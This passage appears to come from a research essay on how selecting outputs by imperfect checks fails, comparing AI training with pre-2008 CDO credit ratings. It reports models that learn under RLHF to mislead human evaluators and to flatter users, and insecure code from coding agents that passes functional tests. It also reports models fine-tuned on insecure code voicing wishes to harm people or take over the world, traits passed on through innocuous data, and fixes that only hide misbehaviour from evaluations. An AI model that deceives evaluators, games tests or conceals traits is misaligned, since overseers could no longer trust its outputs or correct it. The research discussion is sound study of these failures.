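| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The readers' error rate was 58.5%, worse than random guessing. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and still made more mistakes. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and was laid out so clearly that the error was easy to find.

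To check the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for being correct. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. Only the reward differed between the two kinds of training, so it probably caused the difference in results.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model never saw the passages. As a result, the trained model could hardly learn to answer correctly and instead learned to sound convincing.

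When they supplied the full passages and used a newer model, Llama 3.1, training on the Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model. About 30% of the programming puzzles were also cut off, and a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code.

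Wen and colleagues replied, in the LessWrong version of the critique, that many companies cut off long inputs in training and that real evaluators often have no time to read a long source. That is a fair description of some evaluators, but in the question-answering experiment the model lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, and the reward then favored arguments that hid this. The experiment therefore combines a missing capability with a faulty reward, so its error rates are weak evidence about models that can do the task.

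GPT-4o, a larger model in public use, provides evidence. OpenAI withdrew an update to it in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), the company blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The reward seems to explain the flattery in this case. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' ratings has misled people in practice. They doubt only that Wen's experiment shows how much this happens when companies train on the judgments of paid evaluators.

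Extreme flattery is easy to see, and users noticed it within days of using the model. People find it much harder to notice a false answer that agrees with what they already believe.

### Training and selection on passing tests

A test can be stricter than a hurried reader, but it also misses whatever it does not measure. SusVibes, a benchmark first posted in December 2025, shows how much this can matter for security. Its name refers to vibe coding, which means asking for software in plain language and barely reviewing the result.

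In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 186 tasks from features of real open-source projects that a programmer had once written insecurely and later repaired. The tasks covered 79 kinds of security weakness. For each task, they removed the feature and had an AI agent write a request that described only what the feature should do. A coding agent then had to write the feature again. One set of tests checked whether it worked and another whether it was secure.

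The best-performing agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Someone who accepted all the code that passed the functional tests would therefore have accepted vulnerable code about four times out of five. Across the twelve combinations of model and agent software, between 59% and 86% of the working solutions were vulnerable.

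One of the tasks closely resembles the developer's problem. The agent had to write the part of Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, that checks a password. The secure version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's version skipped that work and replied at once. The code worked, but a stranger could find out which usernames existed by timing the replies.

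Zhao and colleagues chose only features that a person had already got wrong, so these rates do not apply to code in general, and we can't conclude from them that the agents were worse than human programmers. The rates also describe only models from 2025.

When Zhao and colleagues told the Claude agent which kind of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share with working code fell slightly, from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the figures were 14.5% and 50.0%. Naming the weakness should have helped more if the agent could write secure code and merely had no reason to. This suggests that so much of the working code was insecure partly because the agent lacked the capability to make it secure.

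The agents may have inherited similar mistakes from public code, since people had written all these features insecurely before. The training reward may also have contributed. Gemini 3 Pro wrote working code far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on tasks that all the models solved, its code was secure less often (21.4% against 30.4%). We would expect a result like this if training had rewarded working code and ignored security, but the two models differ in many other ways.

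In *SecureVibe* (September 2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues came closer to an answer by training a model to write secure code. They first compared GPT 5.6 Sol, which writes fairly secure code, with Qwen 3.5 35B, whose code is less secure, on tasks that both solved. Qwen was less than half as likely as GPT to plan and test effectively for risks that the request did not mention, and it tended to stop once its code worked.

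The researchers then trained Qwen on about 1,650 examples. Most were coding tasks, but in 95 the model had to work out the security requirements behind a request, and in 110 it had to write security tests. They then trained two versions further. One earned half a point for code that worked but was not secure, and a full point for code that was both. The other learned to write, without a hint, what it would have written with a hint about the weakness.

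The version that learned from hints did best on 78 SusVibes tasks involving kinds of weakness absent from its training. The share of tasks with working code rose from 20.5% to 38.5%, and the share with working and secure code rose from 7.7% to 19.2%. Training for security also improved Qwen's results by up to 4.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks.

Qwen's code therefore did not have to be insecure to work. The theorem about neglected attributes concerns a system that has already used up its resources. Qwen was not at that limit, and training could improve both security and functionality, though half of the working solutions to those 78 tasks were still vulnerable afterward. A trade-off may still appear closer to the limit. On another benchmark, adding the hints raised the share of secure solutions from 12.7% to 15.3% while the share that worked fell from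 62.0% to 60.0%, though changes this small may be chance.

The training details also help to distinguish between the explanations. Training on secure examples alone did not reliably make the model's code more secure. On one benchmark, it raised the share of working code from 58.3% to 62.0% but lowered the share that was also secure from 13.3% to 9.3%. On a second benchmark, both shares rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had copied how to make features work without learning to look for risks.

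When trained with rewards alone, the model never succeeded on one kind of flaw, unsafe file uploads, so there was no success to reinforce. The version that learned from hints did better on it. Changing the reward can make a secure habit more common only if the model already shows it sometimes. Neither study trained the same model with and without a reward for passing functional tests, which would be necessary to measure how much of the problem an earlier reward had caused.

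### Bad behavior that spreads from narrow training data

Training can also change behavior unrelated to the task, which people may be less likely to test than the security of a coding model's output. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. When they asked it questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, a result they called emergent misalignment. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way, so the insecure examples were responsible rather than the extra training itself.

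How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterward for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences. To complete one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

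GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of twelve openly available models did so in both runs, and three more did in one run. The two consistent models each had over 200 billion parameters. The models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before their other answers got worse. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

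Other data can have a stronger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the smaller Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

The models in these experiments only imitated examples, and nobody rewarded them for hostile answers. The comparison with secure code suggests that they inherited something from the data, but it is unclear what, because the code examples never mention harming anyone. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some researchers think the training strengthens a bad character that the model had already learned to imitate, others think the model picks up on the intentions the data imply, and others think the training process itself is responsible. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's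 internal activity before this training could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward, which suggests that earlier training also contributes.

Lack of capability seems an unlikely explanation, since larger models were more susceptible. But it is hard to rule out, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also reports that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

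Attempts to fix a bad trait can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a handful of good examples. Most of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behavior. Some fixes also hide the problem, so that a model passes the standard evaluation but still misbehaves when a prompt contains certain cues. The trait is then harder to notice than before for anyone who relies on that evaluation.

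### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An expert could find the flaws in insecure code, but in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data contain nothing a reader would object to. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the main experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed anything that was not a properly formatted list. A "student", which started as a copy of the same model, then trained on 10,000 of these lists. A second student trained on lists from a teacher that had not been told this.

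The first student often named its teacher's favorite animal when asked for its own. The effect was stronger for politicians. A student of the Qwen2.5-7B model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers if its teacher had been told to love him, and in 0.06% otherwise. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

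A simple statistical classifier could barely tell the two kinds of list apart, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trait may lie in patterns too slight to show in a single list. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in a teacher's lists with a random one, keeping only how often each number tended to occur. In small Pythia models, 40 to 92% of the transfer survived, but only 5 to 36% did in another model family. A person who reads a few lists is unlikely to notice a shift in how often numbers occur, but a student model that trains on thousands of lists can pick it up.

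Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on whether the student model got the same opening instructions as in training. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with those instructions and 12.9% of the time without them, compared with 8.9% before training.

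Tang and colleagues found transfer in a Pythia model after training all its weights, so transfer does not always require LoRA. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, training data or designs. Among the students whose preference exceeded that of every control, the typical increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data.

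Filtering training text by content does not reliably prevent a teacher model's preferences from transferring to its students. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned a teacher's preference from its paraphrases of ordinary text, even though the paraphrases kept the original meaning. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced the transfer more successfully by changing the training method, and the students still learned most of what they were supposed to.

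The control students did the same task with the same kind of data, so the difference fairly clearly comes from the teacher. A lack of capability does not explain it, and the original experiment used no reward.

A reward can also carry a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write invented syllables or numbers and rewarded them with scores from a judge, an AI model that preferred a certain animal. The students never saw anything the judge wrote, but in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment their preferences moved detectably toward the judge's animal. The shifts were tiny, typically a few percent in the relative likelihood of two animals, and the students' actual choices hardly changed. Kim and Choi then used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and in some cases these dispositions appeared in the students' answers.

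## Structured finance built to meet credit-rating criteria before 2008

People can also fit a product to a known test without AI. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned home loans and other debts into securities and designed them to earn the highest credit ratings. The banks were the generators, and the selectors were investors who relied on the rating, the attribute they could see, to decide what to buy.

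A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a security is to miss its payments, or of how much its holders can expect to lose. The three main agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Ratings run from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to C or D, with plus and minus signs for intermediate steps. Securities rated BBB− or higher are investment grade.

Many investors had little choice but to use ratings. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) explains that the capital banks and insurers had to hold depended on the ratings of their assets, and that pension funds faced similar limits. A fund restricted to investment-grade securities could buy an AAA security backed by a pool of B-rated company loans, but not the loans themselves.

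### Pooling and tranching

A bank creates a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) by pooling many loans or bonds and selling claims on the pool's payments. These claims, called tranches, are ranked by priority. Junior tranches take the first losses, and senior tranches lose money only after the junior ones have lost everything.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford explain this with two bonds in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2008). Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and issues two $1 claims. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, and the senior claim fails only if both default. If defaults are independent, the junior claim fails 19% of the time and the senior claim fails 1% of the time (10% × 10%), which makes the senior claim far safer than either bond.

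If the two bonds always default together, however, the senior claim fails 10% of the time and is no safer than a single bond. In general, if the defaults have a correlation of *ρ*, the senior claim fails with probability

0.1² + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1% + 9% × *ρ*

A correlation of only 0.2 therefore nearly triples the risk, from 1% to 2.8%.

Larger pools produce more safe claims. With three independent bonds, the senior claim fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the junior one 27.1%, so two of the three are safer than the bonds behind them. The bank can also reuse the risky junior claims. If it pools those from two separate pairs of bonds and divides the pool the same way, the new senior claim fails only 19% × 19% = 3.6% of the time. A CDO made from the tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

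### How small errors change the ratings

Coval and colleagues then simulated something closer to the real market, with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, which corresponds to a BB+ rating, just below investment grade. A bond that defaulted still paid half its face value. Defaults within a pool had a correlation of 0.2, and defaults in different pools were independent.

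In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the middle tranche absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. The senior tranche, which made up 88% of the pool, earned an AAA rating, and the middle tranche earned BBB−. The researchers then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided the new pool at the same points. All but the lowest 6% of the new pool earned AAA, although the pool consisted entirely of BBB− securities.

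These ratings are correct only if the assumptions behind them are correct. The table shows what the tranches' ratings should be if defaults are more closely correlated or more common than expected.

| Tranche | As assumed | Correlation 0.4, not 0.2 | Default rate 7.5%, not 5% | Default rate 10%, not 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, made from bonds | AAA | A+ | AAA | A+ |
| Middle, made from bonds | BBB− | BB− | B+ | CCC |
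| Senior, made from middle tranches | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Middle, made from middle tranches | AAA | B+ | BBB− | Below the scale |

A default rate of 7.5% would lower the bonds' rating only from BB+ to BB−, but would lower the last tranche in the table from AAA almost to junk. At a 10% default rate, that tranche would lose half its expected payoff, while the senior tranche made directly from bonds would lose 0.01%.

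Repooling tranches magnifies errors because each middle tranche is already sensitive to them. When the default rate doubles, the expected payoff of a middle tranche falls by about 8%. A pool of 40 such tranches then loses, on average, more than the 6% that its junior tranche can absorb, so the next tranche starts to lose money.

Many real CDOs had this layered structure. By 2006, 55% of CDOs by value held other structured securities, up from 2.6% in 1998, according to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite. The assumption that different pools are independent also made these CDOs look safer than they were. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007 and found that an average of 70% of their assets were securities backed by home loans. Most of the rest were tranches of other CDOs, which also depended on housing. A nationwide fall in house prices could therefore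 damage nearly all the pools at once.

### Two attributes the ratings did not show

An investor who looked only at ratings could not distinguish between the two AAA tranches made from middle tranches, although one kept its rating when the default rate doubled and the other became nearly worthless as a safe investment. A rating is a single estimate of a security's risk and does not show how much that estimate would change if the assumptions were slightly wrong. Coval and colleagues suggest treating the assumptions as uncertain when calculating ratings, which would have greatly reduced the number of AAA securities banks could issue.

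Ratings also left out whether losses would come in good or bad economic times. Suppose there is a recession 10% of the time, and each of our two bonds defaults with probability 55% in a recession and 5% otherwise, so each still defaults 10% of the time overall. If defaults are independent given the state of the economy, the senior claim fails about 30% of the time in a recession and 0.25% of the time otherwise, or 3.25% overall. Recessions account for 55% of each bond's defaults but 93% of the senior claim's failures.

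This concentration increases in a large pool, because the bad luck of individual borrowers averages out. Only trouble across the whole economy can then cause losses big enough to reach the senior tranche. Coval and colleagues contrast such tranches with catastrophe bonds, which repay investors unless a disaster such as a hurricane occurs. A catastrophe bond and a senior tranche may be equally likely to default, but the tranche defaults when its owner's other investments are probably doing badly too. Investors should therefore demand a much higher return for holding the tranche.

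Many AAA tranches attracted investors by paying more than AAA corporate bonds, but the extra return was too small to make up for this risk. As Coval and colleagues point out, banks could offer that return only by filling the tranches with economy-wide risk or by getting a rating that was too high. Investors who picked the AAA security with the best return were therefore likely to pick one with more hidden risk. The added risk is a correlated response, like the health problems of animals bred only for growth.

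### Designing securities around the rating models

Banks could run much of the rating test themselves. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, report that CDO designers had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable result before asking for a rating. Many sales could go ahead only if the tranches received specified ratings. If an agency would not give those ratings, the bank had to change the deal, perhaps by making a tranche smaller.

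The models also influenced which assets went into the pools. Moody's gave pools a diversity score, and Benmelech and Dlugosz cite an account of CDO managers who bought securities from other sectors to satisfy it. These included claims on aircraft leases, mobile-home loans and mutual-fund fees. After several of them did badly, many in the industry concluded that no manager could be an expert in so many fields and turned to home loans.

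The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel created by Congress, reported in 2011 on what the people involved knew. In *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its report, the CDO manager Wing Chau describes his job as creating structures that rating agencies would approve and investors would buy. People could satisfy the agencies' models without knowing what the models left out. Michael Lamont, who had helped run CDOs at Deutsche Bank, told the commission that it was not his job to decide whether those models had the right assumptions.

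Some of the largest CDO producers seem not to have known how risky their securities were. The FCIC concluded that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS had trusted their own models and kept top-rated tranches that they thought were almost free of risk. The three banks suffered some of the largest losses.

The other inquiry, by a US Senate subcommittee, found more awareness of the danger inside the agencies. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (Levin and Coburn, 2011) quotes 2006 emails from S&P employees about widespread fraud in home lending and a possible banking crisis. Yet the report found that the models Moody's and S&P used from 2004 to 2007 lacked adequate data on how risky types of mortgage would perform. The ratings did not convey the employees' worries to investors.

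An investor could sometimes uncover a hidden assumption by asking. In March 2007, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what would happen to its ratings if house prices stopped rising. Fitch replied that its model would start to break down, and that it would "break down completely" if prices fell by 1 to 2% for an extended period, with damage that might reach AAA tranches (Coval and colleagues). Investors who looked only at the rating, and didn't think to ask about house prices, would not have learned this.

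### How the ratings held up

About 60% of structured products worldwide had an AAA rating in 2007, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues. Pooling and tranching can justify some of this difference, since a senior tranche can be safer than the loans behind it. But in 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, which held mortgage securities and similar assets. Of the tranches initially rated AAA, it downgraded 14%.

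Griffin and Tang tracked 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 and found that only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings were intact by July 2009. The downgrades were also unusually large. According to Benmelech and Dlugosz, the average downgrade of a structured security was 4.7 steps on the rating scale in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. In the downturn of 2002, when agencies downgraded 30% of corporate bonds, the average downgrade was only 1.8 steps.

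A downgraded security may still be making its payments. But by February 2009, financial institutions had written down their CDOs of asset-backed securities by $218 billion, 42% of all the crisis-related write-downs that Benmelech and Dlugosz counted.

### Competing explanations for the failed ratings

The simulation shows how honest mistakes about defaults could have ruined the ratings, and such mistakes clearly occurred. *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014) draws on interviews with 90 people who worked in or regulated these markets. Agencies had assumed a correlation of about 0.3 between mortgage-backed tranches, but a small experiment inside one agency produced a figure of about 0.8. The group that ran the experiment was not responsible for CDOs, and the agency did not change its practice in response to the result.

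Rating agencies gave AAA ratings to more of a CDO than their own models supported, and honest mistakes do not explain this. Griffin and Tang obtained one agency's model results for the 916 CDOs in their sample. On average, 63.4% of a CDO qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. It adjusted the AAA share upward in 84% of cases. The adjustment was largest in the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, where the share rose from 42.6% to 69.4%.

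Agencies had said they also considered factors outside the model, such as the manager's experience or insurance against losses. These factors could have justified the adjustments, but they explained almost none of the variation in the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also performed worse later, even after Griffin and Tang controlled for CDO type and year of issue. An unmeasured factor may have influenced the agency's decisions, but if so, it did not make those CDOs safer.

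The agency also used a looser standard than the one it published. Before April 2007, over 90% of AAA tranches met only its published default standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA tranches would have averaged a BBB rating.

The adjustments do not, however, explain why mortgage-related CDOs did so much worse than others. The average adjustment was 8.1 percentage points for CDOs of asset-backed securities and 16.0 points for CDOs of company loans. Yet by July 2009, agencies had downgraded 78.6% of the AAA tranches in CDOs of asset-backed securities and only 30.0% of those in CDOs of company loans, although many reviews of the latter were still under way. Wrong assumptions about housing seem to explain this difference better.

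Conflicts of interest may explain why so many errors favored the issuers. The banks that sold the securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. According to Levin and Coburn, an S&P manager wrote in 2004 of meetings to discuss changing the rating criteria for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, testified that banks had complained that he made too many comments on their documents, and that his new boss therefore asked him why he should not be fired.

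Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, tested this explanation by comparing two groups at the same agency that used the same model. One dealt with the banks and assigned the original ratings, while the other monitored the CDOs afterward. Across 355 CDOs, the monitoring group estimated default correlations about 15% higher on average and judged the assets slightly lower in quality. CDOs were more likely to be downgraded later if the monitoring group had been more pessimistic about their correlations.

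These differences remained among CDOs that had already bought nearly all their assets, and among those issued before the mortgage market collapsed in 2007. Changes in the pools or in the news are therefore unlikely to explain them. By the monitoring group's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that no longer passed the agency's test, but the agency had not downgraded those tranches when the group first reported.

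Another possible cause is rating shopping, in which an issuer picks whichever agency will give the best rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for evidence of this among about 28,000 rated securities that CDOs had bought. Securities with only one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded by January 2008 than similar ones with three, and those rated only by S&P did worst. This is consistent with rating shopping, but shopping probably cannot explain most of the collapse, because more than 80% of the securities had two or three ratings. Requiring a second rating would not fully prevent shopping either, because an issuer can threaten to drop whichever agency is stricter.

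Investors may also have wanted the extra return and not cared much about the risk. As with the two developers who accepted guessable links, we can't tell from their purchases alone whether they noticed the risk. Hardie and MacKenzie describe an intermediate case, in which investors could get the information they needed, but analyzing it properly would have cost more than the securities paid.

Hardie and MacKenzie calculated the yearly return on $100 million of AAA tranches after borrowing costs. A simple mortgage security returned $240,000, or $53.25 for each of the 4,507 mortgages behind it. A CDO-squared returned $1.3 million but depended on some 19.6 million mortgages, so it returned only 7 cents for each, which left a buyer little to spend on studying any of them.

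Sellers could have taken advantage of this, and computer scientists have argued that a seller can hide bad assets in such pools where no buyer could feasibly find them. But Hardie and MacKenzie doubt that secret knowledge was the main problem, because banks lost heavily on AAA tranches they had created themselves. I think these losses are good evidence about the banks as a whole but weaker evidence about individual bankers. Their bonuses depended on how much they sold, so some may have seen the risk and left their employers to bear it.

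These explanations are compatible. Errors about housing and correlation help explain why so many ratings failed together, and the structure of the CDOs magnified those errors. The agencies' incentives help explain why the errors usually made ratings too high, whereas random mistakes should have made some too low.

### How far the comparison with AI proposals goes

A CDO designer who adjusts a deal until the rating software gives the desired rating acts much like a coding agent that rewrites a patch until it passes the developer's tests. The simulated CDOs became fragile because of how pooling and tranching work, without anyone intending to deceive.

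The arithmetic of the two bonds also applies to checks on AI proposals. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but they might miss the same 10% if they are copies of the same AI model.

But banks could influence a rating by negotiating with the agencies, offering them future business or going to a competitor, and the agencies could depart from their own models. A developer's test suite is not subject to such commercial pressure. A coding agent that can edit the tests is more like the banks, though it can weaken the tests without any commercial relationship.

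Investors could also compare yields: if one AAA security paid more than another, a careful buyer could ask what risk the extra return was for. A developer choosing between two patches that pass the same tests may see no difference that would prompt a similar question.

This is a single case, and it is famous because it went badly. Designing a product to pass a test does not always make it bad. Banks also designed CDOs of company loans to meet rating criteria, and most of their AAA tranches were still rated AAA in July 2009. The results were much worse for mortgages, where the criteria relied on a wrong estimate of how often borrowers would default together.

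## How the difficulty of checking grows with the complexity of a proposal

An investor could read a CDO's rating in a moment, but judging the CDO's risk could mean studying millions of mortgages. A patch can also be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. The developer with the web shop learns within seconds whether a patch passes her tests, but she might need an afternoon, or an expert's help, to find out whether a stranger can guess its reset links.

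### The generator–verifier gap

The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good proposal and checking that it is good. Wei gives sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a puzzle takes a long time because the solver must try many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Wei also cites a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, although people can quickly check that it works.

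A visitor can tell within a few minutes of browsing whether a website's pages load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. How much easier it is to check a website than to build it therefore depends on the property being checked. The difference is large for page loading and much smaller for security, which may even be harder to check than to build.

John Wentworth argues that checking something is not generally easier than producing it. He thinks the opposite belief often comes from computer science, where NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for those problems, but only because NP is limited to problems whose solutions are easy to check.

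Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

A commenter objected that this compares an easy case of producing with the hardest cases of checking. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall needs precise instruments only if the pile is close to six inches, and can always ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who receives a baffling program can send it back. Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when somebody may be trying to fool the checker, who must then judge correctly whatever they receive. The commenter answered that people can usually confirm a flaw once someone points it out, so they can have AI systems search for flaws. Another participant noted that confirming one flaw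 does not rule out others.

Sending proposals back helps only when the selector notices that they are obscure. The developer had no reason to return the third patch, which was short and clear. The commenter is right that she could easily confirm the flaw after a warning, since she would only need to guess one link. But before she installs a patch, she wants to know that nobody can take over an account, which requires ruling out every way of doing it.

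### When AI models can check facts better than they can recall them

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap. The gap is computational in Sudoku, aesthetic when people recognize great prose they could not write, and factual when someone can recognize a correct answer but not recall it.

To study the gap between supplying and judging factual answers, researchers taught eight openly available AI models 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a given remedy was the cure. The models learned to judge answers before they could supply them. More training usually closed the gap, because the models became good at both. When the models were later trained on unrelated facts, they forgot how to supply the answers faster than they forgot how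 to judge them.

Large commercial models followed a similar pattern with real data from 2002 to 2024. They tended to do well at both recalling and checking recent, widely reported facts, such as stock market closing prices. They could check less widely reported facts but not recall them, and they could do neither for the most obscure facts. The gap between checking and recalling facts therefore exists only at intermediate levels of exposure.

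A model's judgments can also lag behind its answers when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on new versions of the invented facts, the models gave the new answers to questions, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to judge them. A selector who asks an AI system to confirm an outdated claim in a proposal may therefore get a yes from a model that would have answered an open question correctly. She might do better to ask the open question and compare the answer with the claim.

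### Interactions between parts

People often expect the hidden share of a proposal, the part of what matters that the selector cannot detect, to grow with the proposal's complexity. One reason is that the parts of a proposal can affect each other. Suppose the shop's reset links expire after an hour, and a new patch limits each customer to one reset email a day. Each rule is sensible, but together they mean that a customer who opens the email two hours after it was sent is locked out until the next day. Someone who reads the code for only one rule will not see this.

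A proposal with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts. The table shows how much of that total a reviewer covers by checking one pair at a time, first with a fixed 45 checks and then with a number of checks proportional to the number of parts.

| Parts | Pairs | Covered by 45 checks | Covered by 4.5 checks per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.009% | 0.9% |

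If one pair of parts in a thousand causes a problem, a reviewer who can check 45 pairs will miss no problems in a proposal with 10 parts and about five in one with 100. Other problems involve three parts at once. Ten parts form 120 triples, and 100 parts form 161,700.

But most pairs in a real proposal probably do not interact. If each part interacts with only four others, 100 parts have 200 interacting pairs and 1,000 parts have 2,000. The work then grows in proportion to the proposal's size, and a reviewer whose time grows at the same rate can keep up. However, she has to know which pairs to check, and the code that limits emails may never refer to the code that makes links expire. The total number of pairs is therefore a worst case, and how close a proposal comes to it depends on its design.

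### Bad loans that no buyer can find

Even a very short proposal can be hard to check because the calculation would take too long. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a hypothetical contract that contains a 1,000-digit number, which fits in a paragraph. The contract pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. The seller made the number by multiplying two smaller ones, so the seller knows the factors and can estimate what the contract is worth. A buyer would first have to factor the number, which no ordinary computer could do in a plausible amount of time.

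The paper's main result is that securities much like real CDOs can have the same problem. In its model, a seller owns many classes of loans. A class might be the loans in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Each loan in a good class has a 50% chance of being repaid, while every loan in a bad class defaults. Buyers know these probabilities and roughly how many classes are bad, but only the seller knows which ones. The seller divides the loans among many pools, sells a security based on each pool, and publishes which loans are in which pool.

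In the simplest version, a security pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default. Suppose a pool contains 400 loans, all from good classes. On average 200 of them default, with a standard deviation of 10. A security that pays unless more than 230 default will fail about 0.1% of the time. If the seller replaces 60 of the loans with bad ones, all 60 default, along with about half of the other 340. The average rises to 230, and the security fails nearly half the time.

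Suppose the seller has 1,000 such pools and 1% of all the loans, or 4,000, are bad. If the seller spreads the bad loans at random, each pool gets about four, and about 2 of the 1,000 securities fail. If the seller instead puts 60 bad loans into each of 66 pools, about 33 fail. The other pools become slightly safer, but this hardly matters because they were already so safe. Buyers who pay the price of a randomly assembled portfolio therefore pay too much.

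A buyer with unlimited computing power could catch the seller without knowing which classes are bad. For every possible set of classes of the right size, the buyer would count how often those classes appear in each pool and look for a group of pools that contains far too many of them. Random pooling almost never produces such a group in a large market, so finding one would expose the seller. If no such group exists, the seller did not rig the pools in this way. But the buyer would have too many sets to try in practice, because there are more than 10⁷¹ ways to choose 40 classes out of 1,000.

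A real buyer would need a shortcut. We can draw the portfolio as a network, with a dot for each class and each pool, and a line between a pool and every class it draws on. A rigged portfolio contains a group of dots with unusually many lines between them, which computer scientists call a planted dense subgraph. Arora and colleagues assume that, for certain sizes, no efficient algorithm can tell such a network from a random one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Under this assumption, even the largest bank cannot detect the rigging once the market is big enough. The result describes what happens as the market grows, so it does not establish that 1,000 pools are enough to hide the rigging.

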